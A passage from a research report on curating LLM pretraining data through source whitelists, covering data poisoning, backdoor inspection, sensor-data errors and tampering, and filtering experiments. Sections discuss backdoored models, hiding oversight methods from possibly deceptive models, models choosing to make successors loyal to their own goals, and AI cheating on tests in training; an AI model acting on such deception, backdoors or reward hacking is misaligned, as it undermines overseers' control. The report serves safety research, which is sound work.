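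Lopez's examples show that people are trying this, but not that it works. A rater checking facts might find nothing wrong with such a text, since a poem about an awakening machine makes few checkable claims. A whitelist would be more likely to exclude it because of where it appeared, usually on a forum or a personal site.

### Searching every document

People can read only a sample of a corpus, but software can check all of it, and developers already filter every page for quality. These filters remove most planted text, but only because they remove most text of any kind. Graf and colleagues ran a simulation, without altering any real website, in which they replaced readers' comments on archived pages with planted ones. Of the pages whose planted comments remained after text extraction, 5.5 per cent passed the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of those with the original comments. They estimated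 that outsiders' comments could reach the final corpus through about 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of a comparable corpus.

Planted text is a problem for a whitelist of websites too, because a trusted newspaper's page can include comments from anyone. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the article. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added text as riskier. These steps would cost little compared with expert ratings, but they would also remove useful discussion along with the planted text.

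The Chinese standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. This is difficult when the inspectors don't know the trigger, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally unless the trigger is present.

Alber and colleagues instead checked what their models wrote. Their software broke each passage into simple medical claims, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looked for each claim in a database of 416,302 accepted relationships. It flagged claims without a match as possibly harmful. The method caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. It can be used without knowing what an attacker planted, but only in subjects that have such a database. Other software had compiled the database from published medical papers, so the method would accept a false claim that had entered it through a journal. It would also flag a true discovery too recent to be included.

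## Measurements from sensors

The whitelist proposal admits raw sensor data without vetting an author, because a thermometer's reading depends on the heat around it and not on anyone's opinion. A person, by contrast, can write that last summer was the coldest in a century without checking, or because somebody paid for the claim. A cutoff date also matters less for sensor data, because the spread of chatbots hasn't changed how a seismograph responds to an earthquake.

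*Why collect data?* points out that even seismic readings come from sensors that people build, place and fund. Further judgements, many of them automated, follow before a reading reaches a model.

### From signal to training example

The first judgement is where to put the instrument. A thermometer beside a runway may give higher readings than one in a nearby field. Placement also determines which parts of the world the data cover, and rich countries have many more weather stations than poor ones.

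In *Reanalyses and Observations*, the philosopher Parker (2016) argues that even familiar measurements depend on inference. Wind carries some raindrops past a rain gauge, so meteorologists may use an equation to estimate the loss. If a gauge collects 8 millimetres and the estimated loss is 20 per cent, they record 10 millimetres. Satellite measurements depend on inference even more. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) explains that satellites can't measure air temperature directly, so scientists work it out from the radiation that different gases absorb and emit. Ground stations help to calibrate the satellites, so the two are not fully independent.

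Instruments can still be trustworthy. A manufacturer can compare a thermometer with an accurate standard and tell buyers that its readings are normally within, say, 0.15°C of the true temperature. No newspaper article has a tested margin of error, and this difference may be a better reason to trust instruments than their lack of an author.

Cameras usually process a picture before saving it. The common JPEG format discards fine detail to make files smaller, and some phones add detail. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the Moon, displayed it on a screen and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's software produced a sharper Moon than the one on the screen.

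Somebody then has to select the data. Modigliani and colleagues report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and passes about 60 million to its forecasting system after quality control. A rule that discards surprising readings removes those from broken instruments, but it can also remove accurate readings of extreme events.

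Labelling sensor data brings back the problem of trusting text. A camera can record a man carrying a television out of a flooded shop, but a person or a program has to write the caption that calls him a looter or the owner. A developer who trains on captioned photographs needs to know who or what wrote the captions as well as which camera took the pictures.

### Weather records that contain forecasts

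Gap-filling can change the data most. Weather models need a value for every place and hour, but most of the atmosphere has no instruments, so many developers train on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produces by reanalysis. In reanalysis, a physics-based program makes a short forecast for a past date, corrects it with observations from that time, and uses the result to start the next forecast. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues describe the product as "maps without gaps" in *Global reanalysis*.

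The program fills in most of ERA5's values, because there are far more values than instrument readings. ERA5's grid has points about 31 kilometres apart at 137 heights, or roughly 73 million points, so hourly temperatures alone come to about 1.7 billion values a day. By the end of 2018, ERA5 used about 24 million observations of all kinds a day, or one for about every 73 temperature values. In 1979 it used only 0.75 million a day, or one for about every 2,300. These ratios exaggerate how much is guesswork, because neighbouring points have similar temperatures.

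A model that learns from ERA5 can also learn the physics program's mistakes. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls such models "essentially reanalysis emulators". Tests may not reveal these mistakes, because researchers often use ERA5 as the correct answer too, so a model could score worse for being right where ERA5 is wrong. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, tests them against ERA5 but acknowledges that observations only weakly constrain the dataset's rainfall and some of its climate trends.

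Changes in how ECMWF produced the record can also look like changes in the weather. Hersbach and colleagues report that a sudden warming high in the atmosphere in 2000 is artificial, caused by a change of settings. ECMWF later corrected a related temperature bias for 2000 to 2006. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) reports that a model trained on the corrected data tended to predict stronger winds around the pole than the same model trained on the original data.

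### Noon temperatures in a morning map

In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) found an error in ERA5's temperatures that came from the timing of weather reports, not from faulty thermometers. Some Ethiopian weather stations often miss the 9 a.m. report and send one at noon instead. ERA5's software accepts reports up to three hours from the time it is mapping, so it compared noon temperatures with a forecast for 9 a.m.

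The software rejects any reading more than 7.5°C from the forecast, and this usually caught the mistake. But if noon was only 7°C warmer than the morning forecast, the reading got through. The software assumes a typical error of 1.5°C in the forecast and 2°C in a reading, so a single station's reading gets a weight of

1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36,

which would warm the morning map by about 2.5°C at that station. Four stations close together would have a combined weight of about 0.69 if the software treated their errors as independent, and would warm the map by about 4.8°C. Here four stations that share a reporting habit have the same effect as websites that copy each other's mistakes.

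The actual errors reached about 5°C and covered an area roughly 1,000 kilometres across. They occurred on about 7 per cent of mornings between 2014 and 2016. Ethiopia has few stations, so each one influences a large area.

The researchers discovered the error through GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5. The sudden warm mornings didn't appear in GraphCast's six-hour forecasts or in ERA5's own temperatures higher in the air. GraphCast had mostly not learned the error, though its forecasts for the region were still 0.14°C too warm on ordinary mornings, even though its forecasts for land were slightly too cold on average. That GraphCast learned so little of the error is encouraging, but the error was intermittent and other data contradicted it. GraphCast would probably have learned an error that appeared every morning.

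ERA5 includes estimates of its own uncertainty, and these were somewhat higher when the error occurred. But at Addis Ababa the estimates were only about half as large as the actual errors, and AI developers seldom use them. Christensen and colleagues recommend giving doubtful values less weight in training.

### Hair dryers, false signals and signed photographs

People also tamper with instruments. On 15 April 2026 a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual jump in temperature. An anonymous user of Polymarket, a betting site, had bet $119 that the day's temperature would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Other users suggested that someone had used a lighter or a hair dryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering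 After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and then filed a tampering complaint with airport police, who were still investigating later that month.

The motive to tamper with sensors is growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that climate and weather bets on Kalshi, another betting site, were on pace for $1.1 billion a year. One false reading in Paris would hardly affect a weather model, because nearby instruments would outweigh it. Somebody who heated a few thermometers in a region with as few stations as Ethiopia could do more damage, especially if they kept the increase below the 7.5°C limit.

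An attacker can also send an instrument a false signal without tampering with it. In 2017 the satellite navigation receivers of at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport, probably because somebody was broadcasting imitation signals. Staged scenes are the equivalent for cameras. The most famous photograph of the Loch Ness Monster, from 1934, shows a model head on a toy submarine, and the camera recorded it accurately. An AI-generated image involves no measurement, but anyone can add a camera's name and a date to the file.

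Some cameras now use the C2PA standard to sign each picture as they take it. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since a device with the right key signed it. This helps detect later editing and ordinary AI images, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. If somebody photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the camera will still give the photograph a valid signature. Some Sony cameras also record the distance to different parts of a scene, which can expose a flat screen but not a staged event.

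The signing can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture it hadn't taken if a user loaded that picture as part of a multiple exposure. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

A thermometer with a signing chip would have signed the false temperature in Paris. Comparing that temperature with readings from nearby stations was much more informative, because none of them recorded the jump.

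### Forecasts, video worlds and robots

Models trained on measurements have become very good at forecasting weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of 12 to 24 hours over ECMWF's physics-based model, so a five-day forecast is about as accurate as the physics-based model's forecast for four to four and a half days. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by early September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's hurricane tracks better than any other public model or the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. AI is not better everywhere; *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites results for wind near the ground in which ECMWF's AI system did better in the tropics and the north but worse in the south.

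*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, usually made by blending observations with a physics-based forecast. Their successes therefore don't show that raw readings are enough.

Newer weather forecasting systems avoid training on data from physics-based models. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, instead trained ObsCast on measurements from stations, satellites, radar and weather balloons. For up to 18 hours ahead, its forecasts of conditions near the ground in the United States mostly had smaller errors than those of three leading physics-based systems. One exception was temperature more than 14 hours ahead, which an American system forecast slightly better.

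ObsCast still needs complete maps to learn from, so a neural network fills the gaps. The researchers tested these maps at stations they had kept out of training and compared the errors with those of a US government analysis.

| Measurement | Reduction in error at training stations | Reduction in error at other stations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
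| Humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

The filled-in values were therefore good, but generally less so where the network had no station to learn from. ECMWF is trying a similar approach for the whole world. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, trained only on observations, that now produces daily forecasts in real time. The prototype has to handle late, missing and faulty data, which researchers working with past weather can clean up in advance.

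Video can teach a model how objects move. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in new places in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from the same year, generates scenes at 24 frames a second that a user can move through and that stay consistent for a few minutes. But internet video is very different from raw sensor data, because people choose what to film and upload, and many videos contain cuts, special effects or AI-generated scenes.

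Robotics developers often alter video heavily before using it. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person human video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Software converted the people's movements into robot movements, inserted robot arms into the video and filtered the results. Much of the resulting footage showed robot actions that no robot had performed.

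### Checking text against instruments

Sensor data could match text in volume. Turning each of ECMWF's 60 million daily observations into a 20-token sentence would produce about 440 billion tokens a year, nearly as many as the OPEN-1B corpus contains. But the text would repeat the same few sentences with different numbers, so a model trained on it would learn very little language.

Most of what people want from a language model isn't in sensor readings. Instruments may have recorded the weather on the day a treaty was signed, but not what the treaty promised or why the parties agreed to it. A speed camera can measure a car's speed, but the speed limit comes from a law. Measuring thousands of right-angled triangles would suggest Pythagoras's theorem but wouldn't prove it.

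A more realistic use for sensor data is to check some of the claims in text. Software would need to find the place, time and quantity in each claim and match them to an instrument's readings. This could work for claims about storms, earthquakes or forest loss, and it would show curators how accurate the sources that report on them have been. But a source's accuracy on these topics may not extend to others, such as medicine.

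Such checks are strongest when different kinds of instruments agree. Some critics have argued that badly placed or relocated thermometers created much of the warming in twentieth-century records. Parker cites a 2013 study that addressed such doubts by using reanalysis to estimate land temperatures from air pressure and sea temperatures, without the land thermometers. It found similar warming.

In the Paris case, readings from nearby stations show that the city did not suddenly warm up when the airport thermometer jumped. Measurements can't settle whether the trader should keep the $21,398, which depends on the terms of the bet and the law on fraud.

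## What excluding text does to a model

Sensor readings can replace very little text, so a developer who adopts a whitelist needs to know what a model gains and loses when its training data omits much of the web. Researchers study this by training models that differ only in which text is excluded from their training data. Most of these experiments filter text by subject or wording rather than by the reliability of its source, so they are indirect evidence about whitelists.

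### Dangerous knowledge

The clearest gains come from removing a whole subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused on models that anyone can download and alter, because users can easily undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software searched the corpus for these terms and passed the documents that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total, to a small classifier. The classifier judged whether each document was really about the risky subjects. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded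 every document the word search caught.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and tested them on questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format that never showed the model the choices side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

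The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning the filtered models. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. That is still a modest obstacle, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Finding good text to train on may be harder, since the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

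Later work suggests that filtering affects larger models more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in, while preserving biology. They compared discarding whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. With the tokens hidden, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they discarded documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The model with hidden tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

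Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of how much a model can learn from fragments. Its developers trained it on English documents, but it still learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A whitelist of websites could let in an unwanted subject the same way, through quotations in approved newspapers.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at handling viral proteins but not others, and that the effect grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also adjusted the model between ordinary training steps to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text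 as a model trained with filtering alone.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a filtered chatbot with web search could look up what its training left out. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented the models from using such passages. No combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood both fine-tuning and a passage containing the answer.

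A whitelist based on reliability would not reproduce these gains, because it would include both accurate science on dangerous subjects and accurate alignment research.

### Text about misbehaving AIs

Beren Millidge's 2023 proposal to remove alignment and machine-learning research from training data also relies on keeping the model ignorant. Millidge argued that a model could not work out its overseers' methods from scratch, so removing a small amount of text would make it much safer with little loss of ability. Developers would hide details such as exact test procedures even from models they trusted to help with alignment research. Millidge suggested that if removing the research weakened models too much, developers could have existing models write plausible but subtly wrong papers to mislead a deceptive model.

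The biology experiments make the first part of this more plausible, but they are evidence against using false papers. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology documents to include errors, then trained their filtered models on the rewritten versions. This often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

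In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested a different worry, that a model may imitate the AIs it reads about. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. For one, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister machines, about 9 per cent of the corpus in all. For two others, they kept everything and added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced a dilemma and behaved either well or badly.

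The test questions put the model in the role of an AI that could gain from misbehaving. In one, it is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions that inspired the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
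| Everything, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Everything, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The difference remained after the researchers trained the models to act as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on everything. Adding good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 1 point for filtering.

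Tice and colleagues think the good examples worked better than filtering because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. They do not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI, mainly because a model trained without it would understand AI much less well and could be worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers about AI's risks. But they see a case for removing narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning.

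Excluding text could also make later training go wrong. A model that has never read about cheating on tests may still find a way to cheat by chance during training. Without having read why people object to cheating, it may not connect the trick with behaviour they object to, and so may be less likely to correct itself.

### Whether the effect on behaviour lasts

Tice and colleagues tested models with simple choices between two actions, and the added documents described similar dilemmas. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a more demanding test. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 models, on 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents. They then trained it to reason through math and coding problems.

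On the original questions, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still did best, though by a smaller margin than before. On more realistic conversations, it did about as well as a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs, and both often did better than a model trained on neither kind of text. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about failures may help a model learn to avoid them.

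In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed how easily later training can override such documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit reduced this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

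Both studies added documents rather than removing them, so they do not show whether the benefit of filtering would last in a larger model. They do suggest that a developer cannot determine how a model behaves just by choosing its pretraining text.

### Truthfulness

The most obvious reason to use a whitelist is to make models more truthful, but nobody appears to have tested directly whether it does. A direct test would be to train one model on sources with high credibility ratings and another on the same amount of unselected text, then compare how often each makes false claims.

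The closest evidence concerns what models learn from contradictory text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. They compared the right answer with all the errors together, because comparing it with a single error can be misleading. If half the solutions to a problem are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors, a model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, even though the model has shown no preference for the truth.

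By this stricter measure, the share that the larger models gave to right answers was about 5 points higher than copying would produce. When the errors followed a pattern the models could learn, the share was about 7 points lower than copying would produce. Scattered mistakes therefore seem to do less harm than consistent ones, which is a stronger reason to exclude coordinated propaganda than to exclude careless but honest websites.

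Keeping falsehoods out may also work better than correcting them afterwards. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. Asked directly, the models gave the planted answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a game where a decision depended on the fact, they made the choice that fit the planted answer 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Training on truthful corrections got the models to state the fact correctly again but did not restore the decisions that depended on it. In another test, based on false posts about bushfires, models trained on misleading wording said that police had arrested people for arson, even when the training text did not inflate the number involved.

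Accurate text does not always produce an accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on human-written reference documents made more false claims than models fine-tuned on model-written ones. One likely reason is that training a model to repeat facts it doesn't already know also teaches it to make confident statements without knowledge. Keeping claims that the model's own internal activity marked as true gave the best results, better than checking claims against outside documents. Pretraining on reliable sources may work differently from fine-tuning on them, since a model learns most of its facts during pretraining.

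### Hand-picked sources and filtered web pages

There is far more evidence on how excluding text affects a model's general ability. Until 2023, many developers believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. The best-known public collection of this kind was the Pile, a set of 22 sources that Alber and colleagues later used in their poisoning study.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, challenged this belief with a corpus made only of web pages. They blocked 4.6 million fraudulent or adult sites, applied simple rules about length and repetition, and removed duplicates much more strictly than usual. These steps discarded nearly 90 per cent of the documents in Common Crawl without judging whether a site was accurate. They also left out Wikipedia because they expected other developers to add it separately.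 The table shows average scores on six tests, mostly of common sense and simple science.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages with little filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4, an older filtered web corpus | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Part of the Pile's disadvantage came from poor cleaning. When the researchers applied their own filters and deduplication to it, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4 to 55.2 per cent, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. The experiment shows that clean web text can match hand-picked sources, but it is weaker evidence that the sources themselves were worse.

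For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained, and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows some of the changes compared with a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Average change | Change on academic questions |
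|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.6 |
| Medical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Other academic text | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt answers on academic subjects more than removing the academic text did. Common Crawl was the largest source, so some of the loss may come from having less text. The researchers add that few of the questions required more scientific knowledge than a model could get from Wikipedia and the web. A test for working scientists might give a different result. Removing the medical papers did hurt medical answers most, by 5.8 points.

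The same study supports moderate exclusion. The researchers used a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Discarding the lowest-scoring 9 per cent of C4 raised the models' average score by 2.5 per cent, and discarding more than half still left it slightly higher than with no filtering. But the benefits were hard to predict. The models got worse at answering questions based on books and became more likely to write offensive text. The classifier also gave low scores to medical papers and computer code, so a developer who used it strictly could lose specialist material.

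The age of the pretraining text mattered less in these tests, but fine-tuning did not remove its effect. The researchers trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned each one on examples from the years they were testing. Performance still fell by an average of about 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. The decline was steeper when the test was newer than the text, and was clear only in the larger of two model sizes. At that rate, a model with a 2022 cutoff would lose about 1.6 points by 2026. Its ignorance of recent events would be a separate problem, since the tests mostly involved tasks such as classifying and summarising text.

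In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a public competition for filtering methods, adding sources such as Wikipedia, books and academic papers improved models trained on weaker web corpora but slightly harmed the model trained on the best-filtered one. *Organize the Web* (2025), by Wettig, Lo and colleagues, introduced WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles. Adjusting the mix of topics and formats improved models, and combining this with quality filtering worked better than quality filtering alone. A whitelist also changes the mix, with more news and research and fewer forum answers and how-to guides, whether or not this helps the model.

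### What a restricted list can support

Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained on an openly licensed corpus called the Common Pile, shows what a model can do with a limited set of permitted text. The first model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, performed about as well overall as Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which was trained on a similar amount of mostly unlicensed text. It scored about 42 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Llama's 35. But it scored about 63 per cent to Llama's 76 on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue.

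This pattern makes sense because the Common Pile has plenty of research papers, government documents and code, but few personal blogs about cooking or sport. A reliability whitelist would probably have a similar gap. Comma was also well behind the leading models of its size in 2025, which had trained on many times more text. Training only on old books and newspapers made talkie noticeably worse than its modern twin.

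Letting a model look things up can make up for some of the text excluded from its training. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was trained only on permissively licensed text and did badly on subjects that text hardly covered. Giving it access to a separate store of books and news as it wrote closed 90 per cent of the performance gap with a model trained on the Pile. A developer could use a whitelist for training and a wider range of sources for lookup, where an unreliable source is easier to remove.

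### How much text would remain

Nobody has counted the tokens that a strict whitelist would admit, so the figures below are rough estimates. The lower ones are for a developer that uses only text that is free to collect. The higher ones are for a developer with licences from almost every publisher and access to about 40 million books, roughly the number that Google had scanned by 2019. A paper counts as 8,000 tokens, a book as 100,000 and a news article as 700.

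| Kind of text | Free to collect | With licences |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (30 million or 120 million) | 0.24 trillion | 0.96 trillion |
| Books (5 million or 40 million) | 0.5 trillion | 4 trillion |
| News articles (0.5 billion or 2 billion) | 0.35 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Laws, court rulings, patents and encyclopedias | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Total | about 1.4 trillion | about 6.7 trillion |

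Each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more. They leave out computer code, which developers can check by running it. They also don't account for quality filtering or the removal of duplicates, which would reduce the totals.

Beam used 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, so the free whitelist would supply about a tenth as much text and the licensed one about half. A common rule of thumb from 2022 is to use 20 tokens for each parameter, and by that rule 1.4 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers now often train on far more text per parameter, because the extra text lets a smaller, cheaper model reach the same ability.

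Training on the same text several times can partly make up for a shortage. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes soon became much less useful. Four passes would bring the free whitelist to 5.6 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of Beam's 23.8 trillion, and the licensed whitelist to about 27 trillion, enough for the whole run. But Penedo and colleagues cite evidence that repetition harms larger models more. A developer could also have a model paraphrase approved documents, but this would add AI-written text, which many supporters of a whitelist want to avoid.

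A strict whitelist is therefore practical for a capable model, but probably not for the strongest model a developer could otherwise build. Most of the text in the higher estimate comes from books, so the outcome depends more on copyright agreements than on website ratings.

### Whose writing disappears

Excluding text would affect some groups' writing more than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues recreated the quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter, which scored text by its similarity to sources such as Wikipedia and books, gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores also did not track the factual reliability of news sources, so the filter favoured a style of writing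 without selecting for truth.

Lists of forbidden words can be even less fair. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list used for C4 had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in white American English. A whitelist of sources avoids this mistake because it doesn't filter by individual words. But it would exclude most writers who publish mainly on personal sites and forums, and communities with little access to established publishers would lose the most.

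A rule that looks fair in English could leave many other languages with almost no text. A language with millions of speakers may have only a few newspapers online and hardly any journals, and commercial raters cover few of its sites. The unfiltered web is also a poor source for these languages. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022), an audit of multilingual web corpora, found at least 15 collections with no usable text. Some were in the wrong language or weren't language at all. Fluent speakers could improve on that by choosing even a few dozen good sources, though the corpus would be small.

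### Learning to recognise bad text

A model trained only on respectable text may also be harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the models more offensive, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of offensiveness, which the researchers could then suppress while the model was writing. With this suppression, a model trained on about 10 per cent 4chan text was less offensive than one trained on none.

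Longpre and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Removing more of the offensive text made their models less likely to write such text, but also worse at recognising it. Models trained after the opposite filter, which removed the least offensive documents, recognised it best. Removing the most offensive 39 per cent of C4 also lowered scores on ordinary questions by an average of 2.7 per cent.

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects a model's knowledge differently from its behavior. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them cannot state it. Rudeness needs no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Rathi and Radford's filtered models fit this explanation, because they learned to refuse medical questions better than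 an unfiltered model did.

False claims can involve both knowledge and habits. Excluding text might remove a model's knowledge of a particular vaccine rumour, but inventing plausible statistics is a habit. A model that had never seen health misinformation might also be worse at spotting it when a user pasted it into a conversation. Nobody appears to have tested this with a corpus selected for reliability.

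### Publishers that refuse crawlers

Some of the most reliable text is missing because its owners have withdrawn it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that within about a year these requests had grown to cover at least 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources.

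*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, reports that 60 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. Suppose a crawler tries to visit 100 sites of each kind, all with the same amount of text, and obeys any site that bars it. If every site that bars any AI crawler bars this one, it can collect text from 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, so the reputable share of the text falls from 50 to about 31 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, since many sites bar some crawlers and admit others.

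Under the same assumptions, refusals would remove 60 per cent of the approved news sites from a whitelist, though they cannot let an unreliable site in. A developer could pay for licences, which favours rich companies. It could also use copies that an archive made before the publishers objected, but these would include no recent news and may lead to legal disputes.

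## Labelling sources instead of excluding them

A whitelist requires a yes-or-no decision about every source. The main alternative is to keep doubtful text and tell the model where it came from. For example, a rumour from a gossip forum would stay in the corpus with a label naming the forum, so the model could learn what people write there without learning the rumour as fact. Researchers have tried simple labels in training runs, but the most ambitious version is still mainly a mathematical argument.

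### Web addresses as labels

The simplest label is a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They trained models as usual, except that the models did not have to predict the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10 per cent of training so that the finished model would also work without one.

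A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test scores of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, so it needed a third less data. Putting wikipedia.org before a prompt to the finished model made offensive text less likely, and putting an invented address, factquizmaster.com, before a prompt improved answers to general-knowledge questions.

The training gain was about the same when the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless code, so the labels seem to help mainly by showing which documents belong together. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model had learned which sites are reliable.

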